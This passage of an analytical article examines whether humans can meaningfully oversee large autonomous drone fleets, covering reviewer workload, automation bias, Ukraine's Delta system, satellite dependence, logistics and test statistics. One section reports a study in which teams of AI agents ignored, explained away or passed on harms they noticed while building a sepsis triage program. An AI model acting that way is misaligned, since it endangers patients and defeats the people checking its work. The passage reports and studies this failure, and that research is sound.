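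The weapons produce 1,000 proposals an hour, which need 30,000 seconds of attention. At 3,600 seconds an hour, that would occupy just over eight people working without pause. If each person spends a more realistic 70 per cent of the hour on proposals, the work takes about 12 people, each responsible for some 42 weapons. One person working alone would have 3.6 seconds for each decision.

Besides giving operators rest, the spare 30 per cent shortens the queue that forms when several proposals arrive together. If proposals arrive at random and each operator handles a fixed share of the weapons, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 35 seconds at 70 per cent load and nearly five minutes at 95 per cent. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 500 metres during the shorter wait. During the longer one it covers about 4 kilometres, and the picture on the operator's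 screen is then of little use. Operators who share a single queue would wait less, but they would also have to review proposals from weapons they had not been following.

The number of reviewers needed grows in proportion to the number of weapons. A force with 10,000 weapons in the air would need about 240 reviewers on duty, and several times as many to cover every shift. If a proper review took two minutes instead of 30 seconds, the force would need almost 1,000 on duty.

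Better software for finding targets can make the shortage of reviewers worse. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American cell that handled urgent targets relied on more than 2,000 support staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has since achieved comparable performance with 20 people and the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help identify targets. Those 20 people can find targets much faster, but somebody still has to judge each one.

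### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tested a much higher ratio in its OFFSET programme. At the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one person in a virtual-reality headset directed a swarm of small drones and ground robots through a mock town. On the main days the swarm had roughly 80 to 120 real machines, plus simulated ones. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

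The swarm commander gave the robots tasks instead of steering them. Adams told Oregon State University that the commander picks a play and makes small adjustments, like a quarterback in American football. For example, the commander could order a search of a building's exterior, and software then chose nearby drones with suitable cameras, planned their routes and sent replacements when their batteries ran low.

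Wearable sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm estimated their workload from the readings every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2 per cent were above the threshold for overload, which amounts to about half an hour in 17 hours.

An operator who can comfortably supervise a hundred robots when the automation works may be unable to cope when it fails. One commander felt "red lined" when the software mixed up real and simulated drones and so could not be relied on to assign vehicles. The commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. On another occasion position reports arrived at least half a minute late, and the commander recalled, "We were flying blind." In both cases the robots suddenly needed far more attention than usual.

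Only two commanders took part, and both had spent four years helping to develop the system. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so the researchers took the figures for visual workload from a model of a different task, supervising a single large drone. This is a serious gap because so much of the job is visual. One person commanded the swarm, but it took a team to change batteries, act as safety spotters and operate the software that relayed orders.

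Congestion was a limit as well as attention. DARPA wanted to launch 250 vehicles from a small area, and *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) studied how the vehicles got in one another's way.

The most important limitation for weapons is that the "enemies" were printed tags, similar to QR codes. Cameras read each tag and software looked up what it stood for, so the commander never had to decide whether someone was a soldier. Adams and colleagues accept that less reliable recognition might increase the workload. They had tried live video at earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the radio links could not carry enough of them.

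OFFSET is therefore good evidence that a trained person can direct a hundred robots, but very weak evidence that the same person could judge their targets. A commander who took 30 seconds for each review and worked at 70 per cent load could approve 84 targets an hour, but would have no time left to command the swarm.

### Automation bias

An operator who accepts whatever the software proposes can easily get through 1,000 targets an hour. On paper, a person has still approved every attack. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini warn that time pressure, limited human attention and opaque software can together leave people with little influence over decisions they formally control.

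Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, studied it with an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators whose job was to approve its choice became significantly less accurate, according to ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. (ICRAC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, is a group of scholars who want restrictions on autonomous weapons.)

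In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how time pressure affects medical experts' use of AI advice. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with advice from an AI. The experts judged half the images under time pressure. The advice improved their performance overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases an expert abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI, so these errors became larger, though not more frequent. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

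Weapons operators may do worse than the pathologists, who had already formed their own opinion of every image. But the effect of time pressure is unclear. Rosbach and colleagues cite some earlier experiments in which hurried people relied more on automation and others in which they relied on it less.

The most relevant recent evidence on soldiers is more encouraging. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point a survey with a target-identification task. The cadets made an initial choice, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their minds. They showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same experiment earlier. The researchers think military education may be the reason but say they cannot prove it. Half the cadets finished the survey within 12 minutes, so the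 study doesn't show how they would perform in the sixth hour of a shift, with a new target every few seconds.

People can also trust a computer too little. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments in which AI advice had no detectable effect on people's decisions, apparently because they trusted what they could see for themselves. Someone reviewing a drone's proposals usually has no such independent view and sees only the image the software has already labelled.

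Better software doesn't necessarily make its operators better at catching mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. If 1 per cent of the 1,000 hourly proposals are wrong, the operators have to find ten bad ones among 990 good ones, and after a few quiet hours they may well stop looking.

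How often this happens in war is uncertain. Early reports said Israeli operators had only seconds to review targets in Gaza from Lavender, a system that recommends suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably incorrect. They put more weight on the confidence level commanders had decided to accept before anyone reviewed a target.

### Ways to reduce the load

One remedy is to approve targets in groups. If the 1,000 proposals came in groups of ten and each group took a minute to review, three people could do the work of 12. The operator still judges whether the group is a military target and whether this is the right time to attack it, but has only six seconds per vehicle and can more easily miss an ambulance in the middle of a convoy. The method suits a column on a road much better than vehicles in a town, because groups can scatter.

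Another remedy is supervision by exception, in which the weapons proceed unless something needs a person's attention. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine seems to be moving toward this. According to NDTV, it says faster warfare may require completely autonomous systems but also warns against over-reliance on AI.

Supervision by exception can work in two ways. The simpler is a veto timer, like the one in the earlier example of 500 drones. The operator still has to review every target, and one person with 500 weapons still has only 3.6 seconds for each. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* describes a hypothetical drone that requests permission to strike a vehicle 15 seconds before it enters a residential area. The operator is still thinking when three seconds remain, and the drone attacks with one second left, killing six civilians.

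ICRAC rejects short veto windows because they reinforce automation bias and reverse the legal presumption that protects civilians in cases of doubt. A veto also needs a working radio link. If an enemy jams the link, the operator's silence looks the same as consent. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* asks whether someone who supervises a fleet but cannot intervene in real time has meaningful control. An operator with only a short veto window over hundreds of weapons surely does not, unless they can stop the whole fleet at once.

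In the other version, software refers only doubtful cases to a person. If it referred 5 per cent of the 1,000 proposals, one operator could review them in 25 minutes of each hour. The operator would have time to judge those cases carefully but would not see the other 950. If 1 per cent of those 950 were wrong, the weapons would make nine or ten mistaken attacks an hour.

This arrangement depends on the software recognising when it is likely to be wrong. Olsen and Goodrich describe a security guard whose system shows the cameras that have detected the most movement. In a windstorm, the guard sees nothing but waving trees. An enemy could create the same problem by setting out decoys that swamp the operator with doubtful cases.

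Commanders can also set limits before launch. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, distinguishes what a weapon does by itself after activation from "mission autonomy", which people keep by deciding its task and constraints beforehand. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the instructions patients leave for medical care in case they can no longer decide. A commander might specify the kinds of target, the area, the hours and the maximum number of attacks.

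This remedy scales best, because planning a mission carefully may take two hours whether it involves five drones or 500. It also lets people consult maps, intelligence and lawyers before they decide. The commander judges what the weapons are likely to encounter and whether the expected harm to civilians is acceptable, but nobody assesses the situations that actually arise after launch, such as a bus turning up.

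According to Schraagen, the philosopher Eggert objects that human control before activation doesn't prove that control is unnecessary afterwards, since the machine still chooses the individual targets. Schraagen replies that if those choices depart from what the commander intended, the weapon was not properly tested. This reply relies heavily on testing, but he argues elsewhere in the same chapter that drones tested in peacetime are not robust enough for war.

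Careful planning can also fail. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but planners had relied on faulty maps and a review missed the error. If the same coordinates had gone to 500 autonomous weapons, all of them would have searched the wrong place.

Limits set in advance are easiest to justify when the targets are military objects that are hard to mistake for anything else, such as warships at sea or air-defence radars far from a town. For other targets, the limits would work better if a person also reviewed doubtful cases, although that would bring back some of the staffing problem.

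### Whether a human veto improves decisions

Some writers doubt that last-minute human approval is worth preserving. In Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues that it is least reliable where the stakes are highest. He imagines soldiers who have heard that a threat is connected with a white van and, when one appears, have to judge it by its movements and surroundings. He argues that designers can build those clues into software if they are systematic enough to guide a person, and that in situations too unusual for the software, a frightened and tired person is unlikely to do better.

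Research on people working with AI gives him some support. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. A person who overrules a more accurate system will often replace a right answer with a wrong one.

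Combinations of people and AI were more promising in tasks where people outperformed the AI, so the case against a veto depends on how good the software is. Cummings made this point in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She thought approving attacks under intense time pressure was very far from meaningful control, but computer vision was too unreliable to replace people against moving targets. Recognition software has improved a great deal since then, but it still seems right to require, as she did, that the makers and the military prove it does better than people in similar circumstances before it is used.

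The experiments may also understate what people can contribute. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that many study designs prevent participants from learning when to rely on the AI. In principle, armies could train operators on thousands of past cases and tell them which of the AI's proposals were wrong. In combat, though, an operator may never find out what a drone hit.

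A better reply to Santoro is that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. Someone who can only approve or reject proposals can prevent a mistaken attack but cannot add one. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong, and a mediocre reviewer stops 20 of them but also blocks 95 of the 950 good ones. The share of correct decisions falls from 95 to 87.5 per cent, yet the number of mistaken attacks falls from 50 to 30. The veto is worthwhile if a mistaken attack is at least five times as bad as a missed target. Most people would say it is if the mistake kills a family and the missed target is a parked truck, but if the missed target is a missile about to hit a crowded ship, the veto could lead to far more deaths than it prevents.

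Santoro is right that commanders should decide on this trade-off in advance instead of leaving it to each operator. He would have operators watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, which is more realistic for one person supervising 500 weapons. Someone with 3.6 seconds per target can't assess a white van, but might notice that the software has proposed 40 white vans in an hour when it normally proposes four. The operator would then need the authority and a working link to stop all 500 weapons.

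## Software, radio links and supply for large fleets

An order to stop 500 weapons works only if software can address each one and a radio signal reaches it. Five drones can share a laptop and a radio channel, and their crew can carry the spare batteries in a rucksack. A fleet of thousands needs software to assign targets and airspace, far more radio capacity, and enough factories and lorries to replace the drones it loses.

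### One target in Ukraine's Delta system

Ukrainian forces use Delta to coordinate their drones, which are mostly piloted and come in about 400 types. Volunteers began building it in the 2010s because target reports reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, often after the target had left. Radio Svoboda's *Враг на ладони* describes Delta's main parts: a live battlefield map; Vezha, which analyses drone video with AI; Target Hub, which divides targets among neighbouring units; and Mission Control, which records each crew's drone, launch point, route and task.

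Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Hé lộ vũ khí uy lực nhất của Ukraine* describes a Ukrainian drone attack on one Russian soldier. In an underground command post, software draws coloured frames around objects in the video: green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian and orange for unidentified. A red frame appears around a running man. A duty officer types in his coordinates, which marks his position on every nearby unit's map, and three attack drones take off within minutes. The first misses. The officer sends the location and the video to drone crews in two other units so they can continue the hunt.

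The software found the soldier, but people decided to attack him. Commanders say Delta has cut the time between detection and attack to three to five minutes, from about 20, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Секрет українських перемог*.

Each step gets harder as the number of units and manufacturers grows. No staff could watch thousands of video feeds, so detection depends on software to label what the feeds show. Ukraine's developers train Delta's algorithms on millions of hours of footage. But 400 types of drone carry many different cameras, and software that recognises a truck in a sharp picture may miss it in a poor one. Steckler (2026) reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that some Ukrainian units deliberately lower the resolution of their video to avoid detection.

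The software then has to merge duplicate reports. Delta receives reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians who write to a chatbot, so one tank may appear several times. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in a minute, so a report that arrives a minute late gives the wrong position. If the matching rule is too strict, the map shows one tank as two, and crews waste drones on the duplicate. A rule that is too loose merges separate vehicles, and an ambulance could be labelled as a tank that passed it.

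Assigning targets matters more as the number of drones grows. If 50 drones each picked one of 50 vehicles at random, on average they would attack only 32 of the vehicles, and 18 drones would go to a vehicle that another drone had already chosen. Target Hub is meant to prevent this waste, but it can share out targets only among units that use it, which excludes any unit that runs its drones from a maker's separate program.

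The number of possible collisions grows faster than the fleet. Ten drones make 45 pairs that could collide, while 500 make almost 125,000. DELTA's Mission Control module lets commanders allocate areas, plan routes and coordinate flights with electronic-warfare and air-defence units, according to Militarnyi's *DELTA Update Will Allow to Plan UAV Crews’ Missions*. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *The Mission Control module is now accessible to all DELTA users* that this reduces the risk of friendly fire. The module can't protect a drone if its crew hasn't entered the flight in the system. Steckler writes that current air traffic control methods still rely on human controllers, who would struggle to manage large numbers of drones.

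After an attack, somebody has to establish whether it worked. Officers using Delta can see when a vehicle first appeared, which crews have hit it and how many times, so they waste fewer drones on wrecks. The record's accuracy depends on how hits are reported. One maker's drone might report a hit when its warhead goes off, and another's only after a second drone has filmed the damage. If the software counts both as kills, it will remove some working tanks from the map.

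Troops logged more than 1.8 million mission results in Delta in September 2026, about 60,000 a day, according to LB.ua's *Міноборони* (2026). At the start of the year the figure was about 196,000 a month. Much of the increase probably reflects better record-keeping. The defence minister ordered the launch of Mission Control across the forces only at the end of January, as the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem* (2026) reports.

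### Separate American systems

Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told senators in May 2026 that Ukraine's Delta system joins every drone, sensor and weapon in a single network and that American systems do not. CSIS attributes the difference to how each country built its system. Delta's developers added one application at a time as soldiers needed it, and connected modern drones and sensors before older equipment. The Pentagon began with a concept for linking all its forces, called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, and has spent years trying to turn it into something troops can use.

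In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System the core of that effort. Maven was built to find targets, and CSIS argues that it does not plan missions, keep aircraft apart or direct thousands of uncrewed machines in real time. The services are also building their own systems on top of Maven or beside it. The Navy has Project Overmatch, and the Air Force has the Advanced Battle Management System. The Army holds a Maven contract but launched Next Generation Command and Control in July 2025, with one team under Lockheed Martin and another under the newer arms maker Anduril.

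Drone makers also add their own software. AeroVironment sells AV_Halo Command and Anduril sells Lattice, but CSIS says each solves the problem only for its maker's drones. A soldier with drones from both companies could need two screens, and neither could send the nearest drone to a target if the other company had built it. In May 2026 the Army gathered manufacturers at Fort Carson for Operation Jailbreak, an effort to make their systems communicate through open interfaces. CSIS considers this a workaround for a fragmented design.

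The contrast is fair, but Ukraine's army largely resisted Delta for years and kept using paper maps and radios until Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The American fragmentation is also partly a choice to protect secrets. Rob Lee, an American military analyst cited by Radio Svoboda, says that even junior Ukrainian commanders can use Delta, with some restrictions, while American forces give fewer people access because they fear leaks.

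At a 2025 exercise with NATO troops in Estonia, a Ukrainian team of about ten people using Delta notionally destroyed 17 vehicles and struck 30 other targets in half a day. Poor tactics contributed to the losses. One participant recalled that NATO's troops moved about and pitched tents without any camouflage. Germany is now set to become the first NATO country to adopt Delta (Mukhina, 2026, *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*). Germany will not get Ukraine's combat data, so it will presumably have to find other footage to train the software.

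### Replicator's integration faults

Replicator had trouble with integration as well as production. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that some systems were unreliable, and that some were unfinished or existed only as concepts when officials chose them. The systems also fitted poorly into existing command structures, and the Pentagon struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones and attack with them. Without that software, the drones Replicator delivered could not operate as a coordinated force.

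In the summer of 2025 a software glitch caused two autonomous boats to collide during a test off California. The Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which was also supplying autonomy software for Replicator.

Some of the faults were organisational. Two officials who had worked on Replicator told Steckler that one office managed the Switchblade as an aircraft while another managed it as a munition. According to Steckler, the programme also produced no new doctrine, so units received the machines without guidance on how to use them.

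Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, warned Congress in 2023 that integration should be Replicator's main concern. In *Outside Perspectives on the DoD's Replicator Program*, he argued that China could field targets more cheaply and in greater numbers than the United States could produce successful shots at them. He thought American forces would gain more by combining existing machines in ways that China could not predict. The faults reported since then support his view on integration, though the published accounts rely heavily on unnamed officials.

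### The case for one common interface

Suppose a military uses 400 types of drone and five coordinating systems. If every type has to work with every system, engineers must build and maintain 2,000 connections. With one common interface, they need 405, one for each type of drone and one for each system. Adding a new type of drone then requires one connection instead of five.

Yamada and Schaefer (2025), in *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost*, want the Pentagon to set a common standard for the messages that assign tasks to autonomous machines. They compare it to USB, which replaced many different computer sockets, and to the protocols that carry data across the internet. In both cases, manufacturers agreed on one layer and competed on everything above and below it. The Pentagon already has several standards, but each service follows its own. In a crisis over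 Taiwan, an Air Force drone might find a ship but be unable to pass the target to a Navy drone within range.

Yamada works for Booz Allen and Schaefer for Shield AI, firms that sell autonomy to the Pentagon, and they acknowledge their commercial interest. A common interface would make it easier for Shield AI to put its software on other companies' drones, but also easier for the Pentagon to replace Shield AI, so their interest is not a good reason to dismiss the argument.

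More seriously, a standard can guarantee that a message arrives but not that both machines interpret it the same way. A message such as "target destroyed" would still need an agreed meaning. Standards also change slowly, and a committee might not keep up with work in Ukraine, where fitting new AI software to handmade and 3D-printed drones takes hours of engineering. Another solution, suggested by Delta, is for one system to become so widely used that makers have to connect to it. CSIS wants the US military to own a software layer of this kind and let companies build it. Either way, a flaw or an intruder in shared software can reach many more drones.

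### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Coordinating software has begun to include AI assistants. Ukraine has developed one called SPECTR for Delta, to help commanders plan attacks. Designers may eventually give detection, merging and assignment to separate AI agents. Research on civilian tasks suggests that such a team could miss dangers a single agent would catch.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had AI agents write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that ran on the same model.

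Programs written by teams of AI agents usually missed more sepsis cases than those written by a single agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An engineer therefore couldn't predict how a team would behave by testing one agent, or by testing a team on a different task.

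The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others. Agents in teams kept to their own modules and were less likely to test the assembled program. When they noticed harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or pass it on. These differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was much weaker for the recommender. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent with authority to change any part of the program.

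Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and the agents built software and wrote consulting proposals rather than directing machines, but a targeting network could plausibly fail in the same way. One agent could correctly identify a vehicle, another merge the reports and a third assign a drone, while none checked whether the vehicle had stopped outside a hospital. A designer could make one agent responsible for checking the whole chain and let it halt an attack, but that agent would also need to be tested.

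### Radio spectrum and jamming

Drones that operate in the same area have to share a limited range of radio frequencies. If 500 piloted drones each send video at 2 megabits a second, together they need 1 gigabit a second. If software on board each drone interprets the video and sends only short text reports at 8 kilobits a second, all 500 need 4 megabits a second, the same as two video feeds. These rates are illustrative, but they show why a fleet can be larger if onboard software reduces the amount of video the drones have to send.

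Along the Ukrainian front, hundreds of systems transmit at once. Steckler reports that drones interfere with one another's signals and that troops sometimes hit their own side's drones. Signals officers must decide which frequencies friendly drones will use and which ones friendly jammers may attack, and every new type of radio makes this harder.

An enemy's jammers can cut whatever links remain. Many Ukrainian crews now fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect. The cable keeps a person in control of the attack, but each drone still needs its own pilot, so it does not help a force that is short of pilots.

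### Dependence on satellite links

Satellite links work beyond the horizon and resist most jamming, but a fleet that relies on one network can lose all its links at once. In August 2025 a global failure of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats drifting off California for almost an hour, according to *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026). The number of vehicles alone had already caused problems in a test that April, when Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load", according to a report quoted in Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*.

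Ukraine fared much worse in 2026. On the night of 13 October, Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began cutting off terminals that moved faster than about 160 kilometres an hour. Some units lost their links at less than half that speed, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Full service returned on 24 October, but Engadget's *Zelenskyy says Starshield has been slowed again, endangering Ukraine's defense* reports that by 12 November President Zelensky was saying the limit was back. By the end of November, the limit reportedly applied only over Russian-occupied territory.

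The limit affected drones that need a link while flying fast. TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026) cites the Kyiv Post correspondent Stefan Korshak on a summer campaign of medium-range strikes that sometimes used more than 50 drones a day. Korshak's Ukrainian sources said the campaign had cut Russian fuel deliveries by road by 60 per cent. The drones flew at about twice the new limit, and the campaign stopped almost immediately after the limit took effect. Interceptors that chased Russia's jet-powered drones had to return to older radio links. Short-range drones were not affected because they use ordinary radio.

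Nobody has admitted giving the order to limit Starshield for Ukraine. Officials told reporters that it came from inside the White House, according to Military Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), while the Wall Street Journal reported that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, gave it. Musk says the US government controls Starshield, the secretary of state says such decisions belong to Musk, and SpaceX denies imposing any limit. Ukrainian commanders therefore don't know whom to persuade to reverse the order.

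Mint's *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022* carries a Reuters investigation into an earlier case. Three people told Reuters that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage around Kherson during a Ukrainian offensive. At least a hundred terminals lost service, surveillance drones lost contact, and an attempt to encircle Russian troops failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

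Price is another obstacle to putting satellite links on cheap drones. During the war with Iran, SpaceX argued that some military customers who paid about $5,000 a terminal for Starlink should have been using Starshield, which costs five times as much, according to *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?* Even the Starlink price exceeds the $3,000 average for a whole Drone Dominance drone.

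There are few alternatives. Ukraine has used an Israeli satellite service for at least one attack, but the service requires specialist operators, and the European Union's own network is not due until 2029. One Ukrainian company has unveiled a satellite-controlled drone with a top speed of 140 kilometres an hour, just under the limit. Flying below the limit keeps the drone connected but makes it easier to shoot down.

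### Launchers, batteries and training

Larger drones often need a catapult to take off. An American company's representative told Steckler that catapults in Ukraine break after about 20 launches. At that rate, a force that launched 1,000 such drones a day would wear out about 50 catapults a day and could run out of catapults before it ran out of drones.

Batteries need a supply system of their own. If 10,000 drones each fly twice a day on a 200-watt-hour battery, charging the batteries takes 4 megawatt-hours a day, or more than 1,000 litres of generator fuel. Troops also have to keep the batteries warm, store them safely and track which ones fit which drone. Experts were still discussing how to power autonomous systems when Replicator reached its deadline, according to Shephard Media's *What's next for the Pentagon after the Replicator programme?* Many of the batteries come from China, as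 do other important parts, and a war with China would presumably cut off the supply.

Spare parts become harder to manage with each new type of drone. Troops can throw away a cheap drone that breaks, but an uncrewed ship is too expensive to discard. One shipbuilder asked Steckler what happens when a seagull flies into the air intake. A crew would clear the intake and carry on, but if the ship is uncrewed, somebody may need to travel out to it.

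Training limits how quickly a piloted fleet can grow. The US Army's new course on small drones lasts three weeks and runs six times a year, and Marine courses take two to 15 days. Ukrainian soldiers told reporters that a first-person-view pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. LSE IDEAS (2026), a foreign-policy centre at the London School of Economics, cites an estimate that the pilot's skill and adaptability determine up to 80 per cent of a mission's success. The estimate is rough, but Ukraine seems to agree that pilot skill matters, since it trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Drones with more autonomy would need fewer people to fly them, but operators would still have to learn when to trust them.

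### Monthly resupply for 10,000 drones

The table compares illustrative daily losses for a commander who wants to keep 10,000 drones ready: 1 per cent of the fleet on a quiet front and 10 per cent in heavy fighting. The price is Drone Dominance's average, and the weight assumes 10 kilograms for each packed drone.

| | 1 per cent lost a day | 10 per cent lost a day |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements each day | 100 | 1,000 |
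| Replacements in 30 days | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Cost in 30 days | $9 million | $90 million |
| Weight to transport in 30 days | 30 tonnes | 300 tonnes |
| Time until half the fleet is gone without resupply | 69 days | 7 days |

Drone Dominance is due to supply an average of about 14,000 drones a month. That is almost five times this one fleet's losses at the lower rate, but less than half of them at the higher rate. Ukraine uses drones even faster, deploying about 9,000 a day, many of which make only one flight. At that pace, 10,000 single-use drones would last little more than a day.

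Heavy losses also change the makeup of the fleet. After 30 days at the higher rate, only about 4 per cent of the original drones would remain, assuming old and new ones are equally likely to be lost. The replacements may well be different models. Ryan, a retired Australian general, quotes Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, as saying that newer technology sometimes overtakes a drone before the military has finished buying it. Each new model can have different batteries, radios and software, and engineers have to connect it to the coordinating system while the fighting continues.

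### Why lost links favour autonomy

Software that guides a drone after it loses its radio link can greatly reduce the number of drones a force needs. AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, according to CSIS research cited by Steckler. To get 100 drones to their targets, a force would have to launch about 670 at a 15 per cent success rate, but only about 130 at 75 per cent. If each drone costs $500 and a guidance module adds $300, the price one Ukrainian company charges, the total cost falls from about $335,000 to $107,000. The saving would be smaller in practice, because a drone that reaches its target may still miss it.

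Most of these drones are still semi-autonomous. The harder case is a drone that loses its link before anyone has selected a target. The designer can program it to fly home, circle until the link returns, or crash somewhere harmless, but each of these options lets an enemy with a good jammer defeat the whole fleet without shooting at it. The designer can also program the drone to find and attack a target on its own. The fleet then keeps fighting, but its drones become autonomous when their operators can no longer stop them.

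Autonomous drones still need a communications link. A drone that has lost contact with the coordinating software receives no update when another drone destroys its target or friendly troops move into the area. Fifty such drones could duplicate one another's attacks, as in the earlier example. Commanders can load maps and limits before launch, but this information becomes less reliable the longer the drone flies.

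Small drones also have little room for computers and sensors. Steckler writes that the best object-recognition models for onboard computers perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. He expects the United States to end up with many cheap drones under human control and far fewer large autonomous ones. That forecast seems reasonable for the next few years, but it would become much less secure if onboard computers improved enough for a $300 module to both select and follow targets.

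## What tests of a few weapons show about thousands

Suppose a military tests a target-selecting drone in 300 trial engagements without a single mistake, then fields 10,000 of them. If each drone makes one attack, that record is compatible with 100 unintended engagements (attacks on people or objects that nobody meant to attack). This calculation assumes that each trial is independent and resembles combat. A fleet can be more dangerous than it suggests if the drones fail together or interfere with one another.

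### The rule of three

If a weapon goes wrong in a fraction p of its engagements, the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want to know how large p could be before a clean record became surprising, meaning less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives, to a good approximation:

upper bound on p = 3 / n

If a weapon completes 300 trials without failing, the statistical rule of three puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The bound is 1 per cent because a weapon that fails that often still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 300 trials. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the trials cannot show that with the same confidence.

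| Faultless trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Unintended engagements in 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 per cent | 1,400 |
| 300 | 1 per cent | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent | 1 |

Medical researchers use the rule when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. In 1983, Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave the classic warning against reading too much into such a result, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026).

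A single failure makes the test much longer. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on judging the reliability of software that learns by trial and error, calculates that showing a failure rate below 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence takes 45 trials if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail. By the same method, one failure would raise the 30,000 trials in the table to about 47,000. A maker who is short of time therefore has a strong motive to blame a failure on the test range rather than the weapon.

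Making trials resemble war may be harder than paying for them. At Drone Dominance's average price of about $3,000, destroying 30,000 drones would cost $90 million, and testers could spend less by flying without warheads and reusing most of the drones. But if an ambulance appears in 1 per cent of real engagements, 300 realistic trials will include only about three. Even if the weapon makes the correct decision all three times, that result is compatible with a 63 per cent chance that it will attack the next ambulance. Testers can stage more encounters with ambulances, but they can do this only for dangers they have anticipated.

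Self-driving cars have the same problem. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) points out that the rarest events often matter most in deciding whether to release a car, so its safety can remain uncertain after millions of test miles. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that developers may also have tuned a system to pass a test they know is coming. If they have, a clean record is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

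### Patriot in 2003

The American Patriot air defence system showed the effects rare failures can have when a weapon has many chances to fail. It tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down with interceptors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it operated largely automatically under crew supervision, so it was close to what Directive 3000.09 calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

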